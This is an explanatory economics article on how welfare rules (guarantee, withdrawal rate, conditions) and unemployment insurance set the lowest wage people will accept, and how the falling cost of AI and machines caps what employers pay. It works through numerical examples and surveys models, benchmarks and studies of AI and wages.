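# How Welfare Design Affects the Lowest Wage People Will Accept as Machine Labor Gets Cheaper

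## How public support changes the lowest wage a person will accept

Most rich countries pay money to people who earn little or nothing, and the rules for those payments affect the lowest wage people will accept. People with no other income have to take almost any job they can get, but a regular payment lets them turn down a bad job, as long as refusing it does not end the payment. Where a machine or an AI system can do a job, few employers will pay a person much more than the machine would cost, so as machines get cheaper, the gap narrows between the lowest wage workers will accept and the highest wage employers will pay.

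Green (2023), in *Basic Income and the Labour Market*, describes two claims that advocates make for a basic income, meaning a regular cash payment that does not depend on work, earnings or job search. Some expect AI and robots to leave most people with low-wage service jobs or none, so that a support system built around work fails. Others argue that a secure income would let workers refuse bad jobs, and that firms would then have to improve pay and conditions. Green sat on an expert panel that advised the Canadian province of British Columbia against building its support system around a basic income. Hoynes and Rothstein (2019), in *Universal Basic Income in the US and Advanced Countries*, point out that how to read evidence about work depends on the purpose of the payment. Someone who expects jobs to disappear may be glad if fewer people look for them, while someone who wants to free people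 from welfare traps hopes to see more work.

### Legal minimum, reservation wage and effective floor

The legal minimum wage is the lowest hourly pay the law allows. A reservation wage is the lowest wage at which a particular person will take a particular job. The effective wage floor is the lowest wage at which employers can find workers, regardless of the legal minimum. Where the effective floor is above the legal minimum, cutting the legal minimum would not change anyone's pay.

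CORE Econ's *Managing hiring and quitting*, part of an online economics textbook, shows how an effective floor grows out of many reservation wages. A language school in Paris offers tutors €580 a week. Françoise, a recent graduate, thinks she could eventually find teaching work at €700. She counts up her benefit and her family's help, what she could do with the free time, how much being out of work would bother her and how long a better job would take to find, and concludes that unemployment is about as good as a job at €600. She does not apply. Other graduates have other limits, the lowest of them €550. About 4% of the school's tutors leave each week, so it has to keep hiring, and the more tutors it wants, the further up the range of reservation wages it has to reach. A wage of €600 keeps 20 tutors in post, €675 keeps 50 and €725 keeps 70. In symbols, the wage w has to satisfy

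m × P(w) = q × N

where m is the number of suitable applicants the school meets each week, P(w) the share of them who would accept w, q the weekly quit rate and N the number of staff.

The effective floor for this school is €550 if it hires one tutor and €675 if it hires 50, so a legal minimum of €500 would make no difference. If a more generous benefit raised every applicant's reservation wage by €25, the wage needed to hire any number of tutors would rise by the same amount, and the school would have to pay €700 to hire 50. If the benefit reached only one applicant in twenty, the school could fill nearly all its posts from the others, and its wage would hardly move.

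A benefit can raise the lowest wage people will accept even if nobody lives on it. *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), an Economics for Inclusive Prosperity brief by the economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner, explains this through outside options, meaning what a worker or an employer falls back on if they do not reach a deal. A worker need not accept a deal worse than their outside option, even if they never use that option. The two sides bargain over how to split whatever lies above that limit.

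Researchers usually measure reservation wages by asking people, and there is some reason to trust the answers. In *Reservation Wages and Labor Supply*, Kesternich, Schumacher and colleagues (2020) offered a one-hour job digitizing documents at home to Germans who had stated a reservation wage in a labor market survey. Each person named the lowest pay they would take. The wage was then set at random, and they got the job at that wage only if it was at least what they had asked for, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. Among unemployed people, each extra euro in the survey answer was associated with an extra €1.16 in the experiment. Among people with jobs the figure was only €0.37, probably because their survey answers also reflected the better offers they expected to get. One hour of typing at home is a weak test of the pay people would want for a full-time job, but the results suggest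 that unemployed people's survey answers are informative about the lowest wage they would accept.

### Three features of any support program

Three features of a program most affect the lowest wage a person will accept. The guarantee is the support a person receives with no earnings. The withdrawal rate is the share of each extra dollar earned that the person loses through reduced support. The conditions determine who can claim support and what they must do to keep it. Hoynes and Rothstein use six parameters, including the level of earnings at which withdrawal begins, but these three are enough here.

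Moffitt (2003), in *The Negative Income Tax and the Evolution of U.S. Welfare Policy*, writes the payment as

B = G − tY

with G the guarantee, t the withdrawal rate and Y the person's earnings. The payment reaches zero when earnings reach G ÷ t. The economist Milton Friedman, who proposed a negative income tax in 1962 (a guarantee that shrinks at a set rate as earnings rise), later suggested $3,600 a year for a family of four and a rate of 50%, so that support ended at $7,200. *Welfare Tax Rates* (2022), a set of lecture slides, adds a term for other income, since a partner's pay or a pension can shrink the payment too.

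Benefits have often been withdrawn at far higher rates than Friedman's. The main American cash welfare program for families took back a full dollar for each dollar earned from 1935 to 1967, then 67 cents, then a full dollar again from 1981. *Static Labor Supply* (Angrist 2024) treats most support in rich countries as a variation on the same formula. The rate can be 100%, or in effect infinite where any earnings end the claim. It can also be negative, as with a wage subsidy, which goes only to people in work or to their employers and, at low earnings, grows with pay.

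Rates also add up when a family draws on several programs. Angrist reproduces 1997 figures for families of three in 12 states that received cash welfare and food stamps. In California, a full-time worker in such a family whose hourly pay rose from the $5.15 minimum wage to $9 lost 89 cents of each extra dollar to taxes and reduced benefits.

Conditions on support can matter as much as rates. A work requirement takes support away from people who do not work or look for work. Moffitt stresses that this requires officials to sort people who can work from people who cannot, which a negative income tax does not.

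### A worked example

Suppose a person is offered a 40-hour job at an hourly wage of w, so they would earn 40w a week. The effort, travel and lost time are equivalent to losing $200 a week, and public support is worth $300 a week. The person takes the job if their income in work, minus the $200, is at least as high as their income out of work. Ignoring taxes and the chance of a better offer next week, the lowest wage they will accept then depends only on the rules for receiving the support.

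If the support continues whether or not the person works, they compare 40w + 300 − 200 with 300. The job is worth taking once 40w reaches $200, at a wage of **$5 an hour**.

If the support shrinks by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the person gains only half their pay by working. That half, over 40 hours, must cover the $200 cost of the job, so the lowest wage they will accept is **$10 an hour**. At that wage they earn $400, keep $100 of support and have $300 left after the cost of the job, the same as if they did not work.

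If taking any job ends the support, they compare 40w − 200 with 300. Earnings have to reach $500, or **$12.50 an hour**.

If the support ends whether or not they take the job, they compare 40w − 200 with zero, so the lowest wage they will accept is again **$5 an hour**. But a worker earning $5 an hour has an income of $500 a week with unconditional support, compared with $200 under the work requirement.

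If the support goes only to people in work, the person compares 40w + 300 − 200 with the $0 they would get without a job. The $300 more than covers the $200 cost of working, so they would accept a wage of zero. Their lowest acceptable wage is minus $2.50 an hour, which means they would pay up to that much to have the job. Only the legal minimum wage then keeps their pay up.

The participation tax rate is the share of a job's earnings that a person loses, through taxes and reduced support, by moving from no work into that job. If the rate is p, the lowest acceptable wage in most of these cases is $5 ÷ (1 − p). With 50% withdrawal, p is 50% and the wage is $10. If taking any job ends the support, a person on $12.50 an hour earns $500 and loses $300, so p is 60% and the formula gives $5 ÷ 0.4, or $12.50. Raising the withdrawal rate above 60% doesn't raise the lowest acceptable wage in this example,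 because a person earning $12.50 an hour has already lost the whole $300. The size of the guarantee can also make no difference. With 50% withdrawal, the wage is $10 whether the guarantee is $300 or $400.

The $5 figure for unconditional support applies only to people whose payment comes out of somebody else's taxes. Hoynes and Rothstein note that a negative income tax is equivalent, in accounting terms, to a basic income with a flat tax. If a 50% tax on this person's own wages financed the $300, they would accept no less than $10, just as under 50% withdrawal. With a 20% tax, they would accept no less than $6.25. The financing matters in practice because, by Hoynes and Rothstein's estimate, paying $12,000 a year to every American adult would have cost about $3 trillion, or three-quarters of all federal spending in 2017.

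A change in benefit rules can raise the lowest wage a person will accept for one job and lower it for another. Green compared British Columbia's existing support for a single adult with a basic income of $20,000 Canadian, withdrawn at 50%. Under the existing rules, the participation tax rate is zero up to $6,000 of yearly earnings, because the province disregards that amount, then climbs to nearly 70% and slowly declines. Under the basic income, the rate would be higher for earnings up to $6,000, lower from there to almost $20,000, and considerably higher above that. By the arithmetic above, the basic income would raise the lowest acceptable wage for a few hours' work a week, lower it for a modest part-time job and raise it for a better-paid one.

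A wage subsidy can also offset the withdrawal of benefits as earnings rise. In 2001 the Earned Income Tax Credit, the main American wage subsidy, added 40 cents to each dollar that a parent of two or more children earned, up to $10,020 a year. Moffitt points out that someone losing 50 cents of cash welfare for each dollar earned would, with the credit, lose only 10 cents. In the worked example, this lowers the lowest acceptable wage from $10 to about $5.56. At higher earnings the credit is also withdrawn, and where this overlaps with the withdrawal of welfare, the combined loss reaches 71 cents per dollar.

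### Income and substitution effects

So far the price of the job has stayed at $200 however well off the person is. On that assumption, cash that people keep when they work cannot change the reservation wage, because they get the $300 whether or not they take the job.

The $300 cancels out only if an extra dollar matters as much to a person with plenty as to a person with little, and it usually does not. Someone with money in the bank may want more pay for the same dull week. If the $300 raised the amount this person would need for the week's work from $200 to $240, the lowest wage would rise from $5 to $6 an hour, or from $10 to $12 with 50% withdrawal. Economists call the change in work that comes from being richer, with hourly pay unchanged, the income effect. Conversely, a person who has rent due and would lose all support by refusing a job may accept less than $200 for the week, so the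 $5 estimate for that case is, if anything, too high.

The substitution effect is the change in work that comes from keeping more or less of each dollar earned. Take someone who works 40 hours at $14 and earns $560. Under a program that withdraws support dollar for dollar, they receive nothing, and cutting back to 30 hours would lower their income by $140. If the withdrawal rate falls to 50%, they qualify for $20 of support at 40 hours and $90 at 30, so cutting back lowers their income by only $70. They have slightly more income and lose less by working fewer hours, and both changes make shorter hours more attractive. The same reform that cuts the lowest wage a person out of work will accept from $12.50 to $10 also gives someone already working a reason to work less. In Moffitt's simulations for single mothers, with a guarantee at half the poverty line, the net effect depended on how strongly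 people respond to incentives. Lowering the rate from 100% to 25% shrank the loss of work from 0.81 to 0.33 hours a week if they respond weakly, but increased it from 2.06 to 2.26 hours if they respond strongly.

Angrist gives the formal version. Write h for hours, w for the wage and y for income other than pay. The response of hours to the wage splits in two:

∂h/∂w = ∂hᶜ/∂w + h × ∂h/∂y

The term with hᶜ is the substitution effect, the response that would remain if someone adjusted the person's other income to keep them exactly as well off as before. It is positive. The other term is the income effect, and it is negative so long as people want more free time as they get richer. For a program with guarantee G and withdrawal rate t, the change in hours is then roughly

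dh = −tw × ∂hᶜ/∂w + S × ∂h/∂y

where S = G − twh is the support the person actually receives. Compared with no support at all, both terms reduce work. Set t to zero and only the income effect is left, which is why Hoynes and Rothstein describe a basic income without withdrawal as a pure income effect.

Hoynes and Rothstein judge that extra income reduces work only slightly. Earlier research puts the income elasticity of labor supply (the percentage change in work for each 1% rise in income) at about −0.05 for men and −0.20 for married women. Using values between −0.05 and −0.10, they calculate that giving every adult $12,000 a year would cut hours worked by 1.6% to 3.3%, before counting the effect of the taxes needed to fund it. The main doubt is whether people respond in proportion when the sum is large enough to live on. The limited evidence comes from lottery winners, whose response per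 dollar does not seem to vary with the size of the prize.

The income effect is sometimes larger than the substitution effect. In *The negative income tax*, a 1981 review of four American experiments, Moffitt reports that single mothers worked about half an hour more a week when the withdrawal rate rose by 10 percent. The usual explanation is that they were making up for lost income.

There is less evidence on reservation wages. *The Reservation Wages of Social Security Disability Insurance Beneficiaries* covers Americans on disability benefits, half of whom would accept 80% or less of their last wage. Those with more income from sources other than work and the benefit asked for higher wages, as the income effect predicts. But the size of the benefit made no clear difference. This fits badly with the worked example, because sustained work ends the benefit, so people with a larger one should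 hold out for higher pay. According to the study, the link between other income and reservation wages should not be read as cause and effect.

The calculation also leaves out future job offers, so people who expect better ones hold out for a higher wage than it predicts. This matters most for unemployment insurance, which makes time-limited payments to people who have lost a job and are looking for another. Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic income and labor supply*, show that once a model includes both job search and income effects, a basic income could in theory raise or lower employment.

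The table compares the main program types on their three features. Its last column gives the lowest wage a person would accept for the 40-hour job above, assuming $300 of support, no income effect and no tax to fund the support. A guaranteed income pilot is a temporary trial of regular, unconditional cash payments to a selected group, and a job guarantee is a standing public offer of a job at a set wage.

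| Program type | Guarantee | Withdrawal rate | Conditions | Lowest hourly wage in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | Yes, for a limited time | Usually everything on taking a full-time job | Recent job loss and a search for work | $12.50, or $5 if refusing the job ends the payments |
| Cash welfare | Yes, often low | High, at times 100% | Low income, often only certain families | $12.50 at any rate of 60% or more |
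| Negative income tax | Yes | A set rate, such as 50% | Low income only | $10 at 50% |
| Basic income | Yes | None | None tied to work or income | $5 |
| Guaranteed income pilot | Yes, for the length of the trial | Usually none | Selection into the trial | $5 |
| Wage subsidy | None | Negative at low earnings, often positive higher up | Being in work | Zero for a flat $300, about $3.57 for a credit of 40% of pay |
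| Work requirement, as an addition to other support | Only for people who comply | That of the program it belongs to | Working or looking for work | $5 if taking the job also ends the support, zero if the full support continues |
| Job guarantee | A job in place of cash | The whole public wage on leaving for another job | Doing the work | The public wage, if the two jobs are equally hard |

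## How the cost of machines limits what employers will pay people

In the worked example, the same 40-hour job was worth taking at $5, $10 or $12.50 an hour, depending on the rules of the person's support. What an employer will pay depends partly on what else could do the work. If a machine can do an hour's worth of the job to the same standard for $8, the employer has no reason to pay anyone more than that. Someone with unconditional support would still take the job, at a wage between $5 and $8. Someone whose support shrinks by 50 cents for each dollar earned wants at least $10, so the employer buys the machine. If the machine's cost falls to $4, a person with a wage subsidy might still accept the job at that wage, but a legal minimum wage above $4 would prevent the employer from offering it.

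The machine cost ceiling is the most an employer will pay a person for work a machine could do. If a machine can do an hour of human work for m dollars, the ceiling is m dollars an hour. The ceiling does not apply where customers will pay extra to deal with a person, or where the job includes something the machine cannot do.

### What goes into the machine's cost

For work done by AI, Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, writes the ceiling as

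W ≤ λ × k × r

where W is the person's hourly wage, r is the rent for an hour on a computer chip, k is the number of chip-hours an AI agent needs to do an hour's worth of agent work, and λ is the number of agent hours that equal one hour of the person's work. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task of many steps on its own. With a chip at $2 an hour, one chip-hour per hour of work and a person exactly as productive as the agent, the ceiling is $2. Zhu's other cases run from 5 cents, for a small model on a simple task, to $10, for a person twice as productive as a large model running on dearer chips. The inputs are rough assumptions based on 2024 and 2025 prices, so these ceilings are illustrations of a model and not measurements of what any job pays.

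In the model, if firms use both people and agents for a task, the wage has to equal the ceiling, because at any other wage they would use only the cheaper of the two. In that case, a more generous benefit that raises reservation wages changes how many people do the task but not their wage.

Besides chip rent, m includes the cost of human checking and failed attempts. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for office work, describes research in which agents of similar accuracy needed different amounts of human checking to reach the same reliability. Suppose an agent does eight hours of work for $4 of computing, an employee on $30 an hour spends half an hour checking the result, and one attempt in five fails and must be redone. Each attempt costs $19 and each success $23.75, or about $3 per hour of work replaced, which is about six times the cost of the computing alone. If checking takes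 four hours, the cost rises to about $19 per hour of work replaced, and free computing would lower that only to $18.75. Cheaper chips therefore hardly lower the wage ceiling when checking makes up most of the cost.

### When cheaper machines raise wages and when they lower them

A machine that takes over part of a job can raise demand for the people who do the rest. Suppose a translation costs $100, $60 for drafting and $40 for checking, and a machine takes over the drafting at almost no cost. The price falls to about $40. If customers then order two and a half times as many translations, translators have as much work as before. If customers order more, demand for translators rises, and so does their pay if few other people can do the checking. If orders grow by less, translators have less work and probably lower pay.

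Across a whole economy, much depends on the elasticity of substitution between people and AI. This is the percentage by which firms increase their use of AI relative to people when AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, works out the value at which more AI stops raising wages and starts lowering them. Output in the model is

Y = K^α × [H^ρ + (φA)^ρ]^((1 − α)/ρ)

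with K for physical capital such as buildings and vehicles, H for human hours, A for AI capital, φ for its productivity and α for the share of physical capital in production. The elasticity σ enters through ρ = 1 − 1/σ. In a competitive market the wage equals the output from one more human hour. Differentiating Y by H shows that more AI raises the wage if ρ is below 1 − α, which is the same as σ below 1/α. With α at 0.33, the threshold is about 3.03.

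To see the size of the effect, suppose AI starts out doing as much work as people and then quadruples, while human hours and physical capital stay the same. Yango's formula gives these changes in the wage:

| Elasticity of substitution | Change in the wage |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | +119% |
| 2 | +15% |
| 3.03 | None |
| 5 | −11% |
| Perfect substitutes | −26% |

Yango uses an elasticity of substitution of 2 and considers it cautious. Most estimates for ordinary capital and labor lie between 0.4 and 0.7, and the highest Yango cites is about 1.3. With those estimates, wages would rise comfortably. But, as Yango says, few people have estimated the elasticity for AI itself, and the older estimates come from decades when most machines needed people to run them.

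The elasticity may also change as AI improves. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models production as requiring many tasks, with machines as perfect substitutes for people on each task they can do. In this model, early automation raises wages because the economy gets richer and people are still scarce in the remaining tasks. As machines take over more tasks, displaced workers crowd into those that are left. Past a certain point, the wage drops to what capital earns, even though some tasks still need people.

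Investment can offset the downward pressure on wages. In the last row of the table, the wage would return to its starting level if physical capital also grew two and a half times. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and the building of new capital. In one of their simulations, wages collapse after a burst of automation and recover once capital has caught up. In two others, machines become able to do every task within 5 or 20 years, and wages collapse as that point approaches.

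### If machines could do every job

Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, call human labor economically redundant when it no longer earns enough to keep a person alive. They define two versions of this. In the strong one, machines do every job for less than the cost of a person's subsistence. If replacing a worker costs $1 billion today, subsistence costs $1,000 and the cost of the machine halves every two years, machines would reach that point in about 40 years.

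In the weak version, the economy still needs some human labor, but too little to keep the market wage above subsistence. The paper's example is a worker who presses the machines' on-switch each morning. No machine can take that job, but so many people compete for the little work left that they drive the wage down.

In the weak version, if a more generous benefit lets some people stop working, pay for the others rises, perhaps above subsistence. In the strong version, a more generous benefit cannot raise pay that far, because the cost of machines caps it below subsistence however few people want work.

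Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a milder conclusion about pay. He assumes that enough computing power can do any kind of work and that the supply of computing keeps growing. Machines eventually take on all the work that growth depends on, such as producing food and energy. From then on, a person's work is worth the computing it saves:

wage = A × CEU

The wage is CEU times A, where CEU is the computing needed to replicate the person's most demanding task for an hour and A is the output from one more unit of computing. If an hour takes 50 units and each unit adds 40 cents of output, the wage is $20. If computing then grew a thousandfold, the economy would grow nearly as much, but the wage would still be about $20. Labor's share of national income would shrink toward zero even though no one's pay fell.

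Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, though some groups could still lose. If the total were lower, a group of workers could leave, set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. Pay adjusts gradually if the supply of computing limits automation, but if the limit is what AI can do, a group's wage drops suddenly when AI becomes able to do the last of its tasks.

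The zone without AI also needs land, energy and materials, and Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if these are scarce and AI competes for them. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, starts from that scarcity. He writes output as

Y = A × L^a × K^b × T^c

where A is now the level of technology, L is labor, including AI workers, K is capital and T is land, and the exponents add up to 1. Nobody can invest their way to more land. If labor and capital both double while land stays the same, the wage changes by a factor of 2^(−c). With c at 0.1, each doubling cuts the wage by about 7%, and ten doublings halve it, unless technology improves fast enough to make up the difference.

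Barnett expects that technology may well do so for many years, until it approaches physical limits. In an economy with only human workers, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because people die and labor becomes scarce again. AI workers need only energy, so they could keep working at a wage no person could live on. Barnett puts the chance of wages below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These odds are his own guesses, not results of the formula. They also don't predict living standards, since people could live on dividends or public support.

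None of the three arguments rests on data about AI and wages. Restrepo and Barnett differ mainly over whether anything besides computing and human skill will be scarce. Restrepo expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy as well. Replying to him in *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers are sure to gain. They argue that rare minerals could hold back growth, and that he compares against an economy with no automation, whereas today's is already partly automated. They also cite research showing that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of people's work.

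### Comparative advantage

One common reply to these forecasts is that people will always have work because computing is limited and has more valuable uses. In the Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Noah Smith imagines a unit of computing that could handle a medical appointment worth $1,000 or do engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth only $200, but the human doctor still sees the patient because the computing is worth more in engineering.

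The cost of using a machine, m, includes whatever the machine could have earned elsewhere. If an AI appointment uses a machine that could have earned $2,000 doing other work, the appointment costs $2,000, however little electricity it uses. But if the appointment is worth only $200, a doctor cannot earn more than $200 for it.

Restrepo argues that this division of work would not last. If AI did only engineering and people did only medicine, engineering would keep growing while medicine did not, and the economy would be short of medical care. It would then become profitable to use computing in medicine too, and doctors would earn the value of the computing their work saves.

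Smith's argument depends on a constraint that limits AI but not people. He accepts that if energy can always be turned into more computing, the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until people cannot afford food, so he wants limits on data centers. Barnett, Korinek and Juelfs, and *Why I'm worried about job loss* make the more basic objection that comparative advantage means people will have something useful to do but does not determine their pay. Even *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, which predicts that wages will hold up, agrees that comparative advantage does not guarantee that people will earn enough to eat.

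### Work that machines do badly and services people want from people

Some work may stay too expensive to automate for longer. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes one of Restrepo's assumptions. Seeing, moving and handling objects feel easy to people but can take enormous amounts of computing. If physical work takes enough computing, people keep doing it for a long time and keep a share of the economy's income. Like Restrepo's, this is a model, and its result depends on how much computing robots turn out to need. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of computer vision that found that, even if costs halved every year, using people would still be cheaper for decades for many tasks that machines could already do.

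*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) divides work by how easily its results can be measured. Pay for easily measured work falls toward the cost of computing, while pay for other work rises with the wealth of the economy. People doing that other work can suddenly lose their higher pay if someone finds a way to measure their results.

Other work may stay human because customers want a person to do it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where human struggle is much of what people pay to see. Restrepo thinks enough computing could make up for the missing human touch in medicine or therapy, which would limit pay there too, though perhaps at a very high level. In *Transformative AI*, a talk at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) separates temporary barriers to automation, such as laws and slow adoption, from lasting ones, such as human connection, sport, art and religion.

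Korinek and Juelfs think jobs that customers want a person to do could keep wages above subsistence if customers can tell a person from a machine, still prefer the person when the machine does the work better, and have enough income to pay. The last condition depends on how widely people share in the income from machines, since a few rich people would buy only so many haircuts. With enough of these jobs, wages in Korinek and Suh's model keep growing even after machines can do everything.

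### What AI agents can do and what they cost

The claims so far come mostly from economic models. The best measurements of what AI can do come from tests on real or realistic tasks. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) evaluates 24 AI models on 690 office tasks. The best agent completed 43% of them in 2024 and 97.7% in 2026. One 2026 model outperforms the best 2024 model at about a hundredth of the cost, though the price per task varies about a hundredfold between models.

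Longer projects are harder for AI agents. The Remote Labor Index gives agents 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, and people judge whether the agent's work is at least as good. According to Scale, which built the test with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the median project took about 11.5 hours and paid $200, or roughly $17 an hour. When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent matched or beat the freelancers on 2.5% of projects. By mid-2026 the figure was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

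These scores measure quality and do not by themselves give a ceiling on pay. An employer who cannot tell in advance which projects the agent will get right has to check all of them. The index also leaves out physical work and projects that involve direct client contact, as Scale Labs explains, so it covers the freelance work that suits AI best.

Evidence on cost is less consistent. In a 2026 *Fortune* article, *The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employee*, Rogelberg reports an Nvidia executive's remark that AI currently costs more than paying human workers. This is a single remark about spending, and Zhu's ceilings of a few dollars an hour are assumptions, so neither establishes what it costs to replace an hour of human work. A useful figure would include the cost of computing, failed attempts and checking for a task that a person does for a known wage.

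There are even fewer measurements of how AI affects pay and jobs. Zhu cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support workers by 14%, with the largest gains for beginners. That result shows that AI can help people who already have a job, but not how many people the employer will hire next year. Korinek and Juelfs cite Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that automation caused most of the fall in real wages among less-educated American workers in recent decades, but that automation mostly involved older machines.

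Other studies estimate how many tasks AI could affect. Zhu reports an estimate by Eloundou and colleagues that 80% of American workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and 19% at least half. These numbers often appear in arguments about lost jobs, but they do not measure hiring. AI may take over an affected task or help a person do it faster.

### A simulated labor market where cheaper AI displaces fewer people

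Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated how AI could affect hiring in a market of 300 people and 25 firms. AI workers apply for the same jobs as people, and firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant. A firm dismisses a person if replacing them with an AI would save more over 12 periods than the dismissal costs, and it adds positions if it expects to sell the extra output at a profit. Wages never change.

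Unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points when AI cost 70% of the human wage and by 9.2 points when it cost the same as a person. The rise was larger at equal cost even though firms no longer dismissed anyone to make room for AI. The cheaper AI led firms to expand from 250 positions to 312, and people filled some of the new ones. At equal cost, firms expanded only to 277 positions and used AI to fill many openings that people would otherwise have filled.

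Costing no more than a machine may not be enough to keep a person in work, even though firms in the simulation choose the person when costs are equal. AI workers apply to five firms in each period, while people find about one opening. Limiting AI workers to one application each made little difference, because they still applied in every period and never turned a job down.

How strongly demand responded to lower prices affected unemployment more than anything else Fofanah varied. Unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points when lower prices brought in few extra customers, and by less than one point when they brought in many.

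These results come from a simulation with invented parameters, and Fofanah says it does not estimate effects in real markets. The simulation covers only AI that costs 70% to 100% of the human wage. AI would cost far less than that in most office jobs at the few dollars an hour Zhu assumes, and the pattern might be different. Because wages are fixed, the simulation cannot show whether people would keep more of the jobs if they accepted lower pay.

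## How unemployment insurance affects which jobs people wait for

The worked example left out the chance of a better offer later. Unemployment insurance gives people who have lost a job an income while they look for another, so it could raise the lowest wage they will accept. It could also lead them to search less hard. Either would keep people out of work longer, but only holding out for higher pay would push employers to raise wages.

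### The search model

Economists usually analyze this choice with a model that John McCall published in 1970. *Job Search, Unemployment Insurance, and Active Labor Market Policies* (Le Barbanchon, Schmieder and Weber, 2024) counts it among the first models to treat job search as a series of decisions over time.

An unemployed person has an income of b while searching for work. Each week they may receive a job offer, with a wage drawn at random from the range that employers pay. They know the range and the odds, but not when the next offer will come or what it will pay. They can accept an offer and keep the job at that wage, or refuse it and keep searching. Since a higher wage is always better, their best plan is to accept the first offer above a fixed cutoff, called their reservation wage, w*.

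To find w*, suppose the person receives an offer of exactly w*. Refusing it costs them w* − b, the pay they give up minus the income they have while searching. In return they might get a better offer. An offer of w above w* would gain them w − w* for as long as the job lasts. An offer below w* gains them nothing, because they would refuse it. The average gain over all possible offers is written E[max(w − w*, 0)]. At the cutoff, the cost of refusing equals the expected gain:

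w* = b + k × E[max(w − w*, 0)]

The multiplier k depends on the chance of receiving an offer and how long a person would benefit from a better wage. For a person who does not mind risk, pays nothing to search and keeps a job forever, Le Barbanchon, Schmieder and Weber's equations give k = δs ÷ (1 − δ), where s is the weekly chance of an offer and δ is the value today of a dollar next week. If jobs instead last about 100 weeks on average and people value future pay as much as present pay, k is roughly 100 times the weekly chance of an offer, so a 5% chance gives a k of about 5.

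Suppose offers range evenly from $10 to $20 an hour. The average gain is then (20 − w*)² ÷ 20. If k is 5 and the income while searching (b) is worth $8 an hour, the cutoff is $14.79. Refusing a job at that wage costs $6.79 an hour. About 52% of offers pay more, by $2.61 on average, so the average gain per offer is about $1.36. Five times that gain equals the $6.79 given up. If b rises to $10, the cutoff rises to $15.37, so an extra $2 of benefit adds only 58 cents to the lowest wage this person will accept.

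In the worked example, k was zero. In the case where taking any job ended the support, the cutoff of $12.50 was therefore equal to b, which is the support plus the value of avoiding the job's effort and travel.

### When job offers become rare

If the chance of an offer falls to 1% a week, k falls to 1. The cutoff is then $11.56 when b is $8 and $12.68 when b is $10, so the same $2 increase in b raises the cutoff by $1.12. The table also includes a case in which offers have almost stopped.

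| k | Weekly chance of an offer | Cutoff if b is $8 | Cutoff if b is $10 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | $14.79 | $15.37 | $0.58 |
| 1 | 1% | $11.56 | $12.68 | $1.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | $8.64 | $10.46 | $1.82 |

As offers become rarer, the cutoff falls toward the benefit, b, and depends more on it. Each extra dollar of b raises the cutoff by about 1 ÷ (1 + k × a) dollars, where a is the share of offers the person would accept. Someone who expects hardly any offers can't count on another one coming along, so they can refuse a bad one only as long as they can live on b.

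The model's main lesson for a labor market with little demand for people is that they would accept lower wages, and public support would largely determine how much lower. Cheap machines could also eliminate the highest wage offers. If the machine cost ceiling were $14, so that offers ranged evenly from $10 to $14, the lowest wage a person would accept with b at $8 and k at 5 would be $11.60 instead of $14.79. If the ceiling fell to $9 and b were $10, the person would refuse every job, and a higher benefit could not raise anyone's pay.

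Unlike the model's b, real unemployment insurance has conditions, and officials can stop the payments if someone refuses a suitable job. This weakens the benefit's effect on the reservation wage. The payments also run out. In Le Barbanchon, Schmieder and Weber's simulations, the reservation wage falls and people search harder as the last payment approaches, and both level off once the benefit has ended.

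### Searching less without holding out for more

A person's weekly chance of finding a job is the chance of getting an offer times the share of offers above their cutoff. With a 5% weekly chance of an offer and b at $8, the person accepts 52% of offers, so their chance of finding a job is 2.6% a week and the average wait is about 38 weeks. With b at $10, they accept 46% of offers and the average wait grows to about 43 weeks.

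That calculation holds the chance of an offer fixed, but people can get more offers by sending more applications. How hard they search depends on what another offer is worth to them. When b rises from $8 to $10, the average gain per offer falls 21%, from $1.36 to $1.07, while the reservation wage rises only 4%. Someone who finds applications tiring could therefore apply much less even though their reservation wage hardly changed.

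A higher benefit can lengthen unemployment even if no one refuses a job. When k is 0.1, raising b from $8 to $9 raises the cutoff from $8.64 to $9.55, but no employer offers less than $10, so the person still accepts the first offer. That offer is now worth 14% less to them relative to staying unemployed, so they may search less. Any extra time out of work comes entirely from searching less, and the wage in the next job does not rise.

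### What unemployed people say they would accept

France asks everyone who registers for unemployment benefits to state the lowest gross wage they want. Le Barbanchon, Rathelot and Roulet (2017), in *Unemployment Insurance and Reservation Wages*, used these answers to study a 2009 reform. Before the reform, people under 50 could claim benefits for up to 213, 365 or 700 days, depending on how long they had recently worked. Afterwards, they could claim one day of benefits for each day worked, up to 730 days. Some people could now claim for longer and others for less time, while a few groups were almost unaffected and could serve as a comparison.

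The researchers followed about 180,000 claims. When the maximum length of benefits rose by 10%, people stayed on benefits about 3% longer, but their stated reservation wages did not change. The researchers could rule out an elasticity above 0.006, meaning that a 10% longer maximum raised the reservation wage by at most 0.06%, or about €1 a month on an average of €1,600. People did not become choosier about working hours, permanent contracts or commuting either. The researchers got similar results when they compared people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50, when the maximum rises by about 30%.

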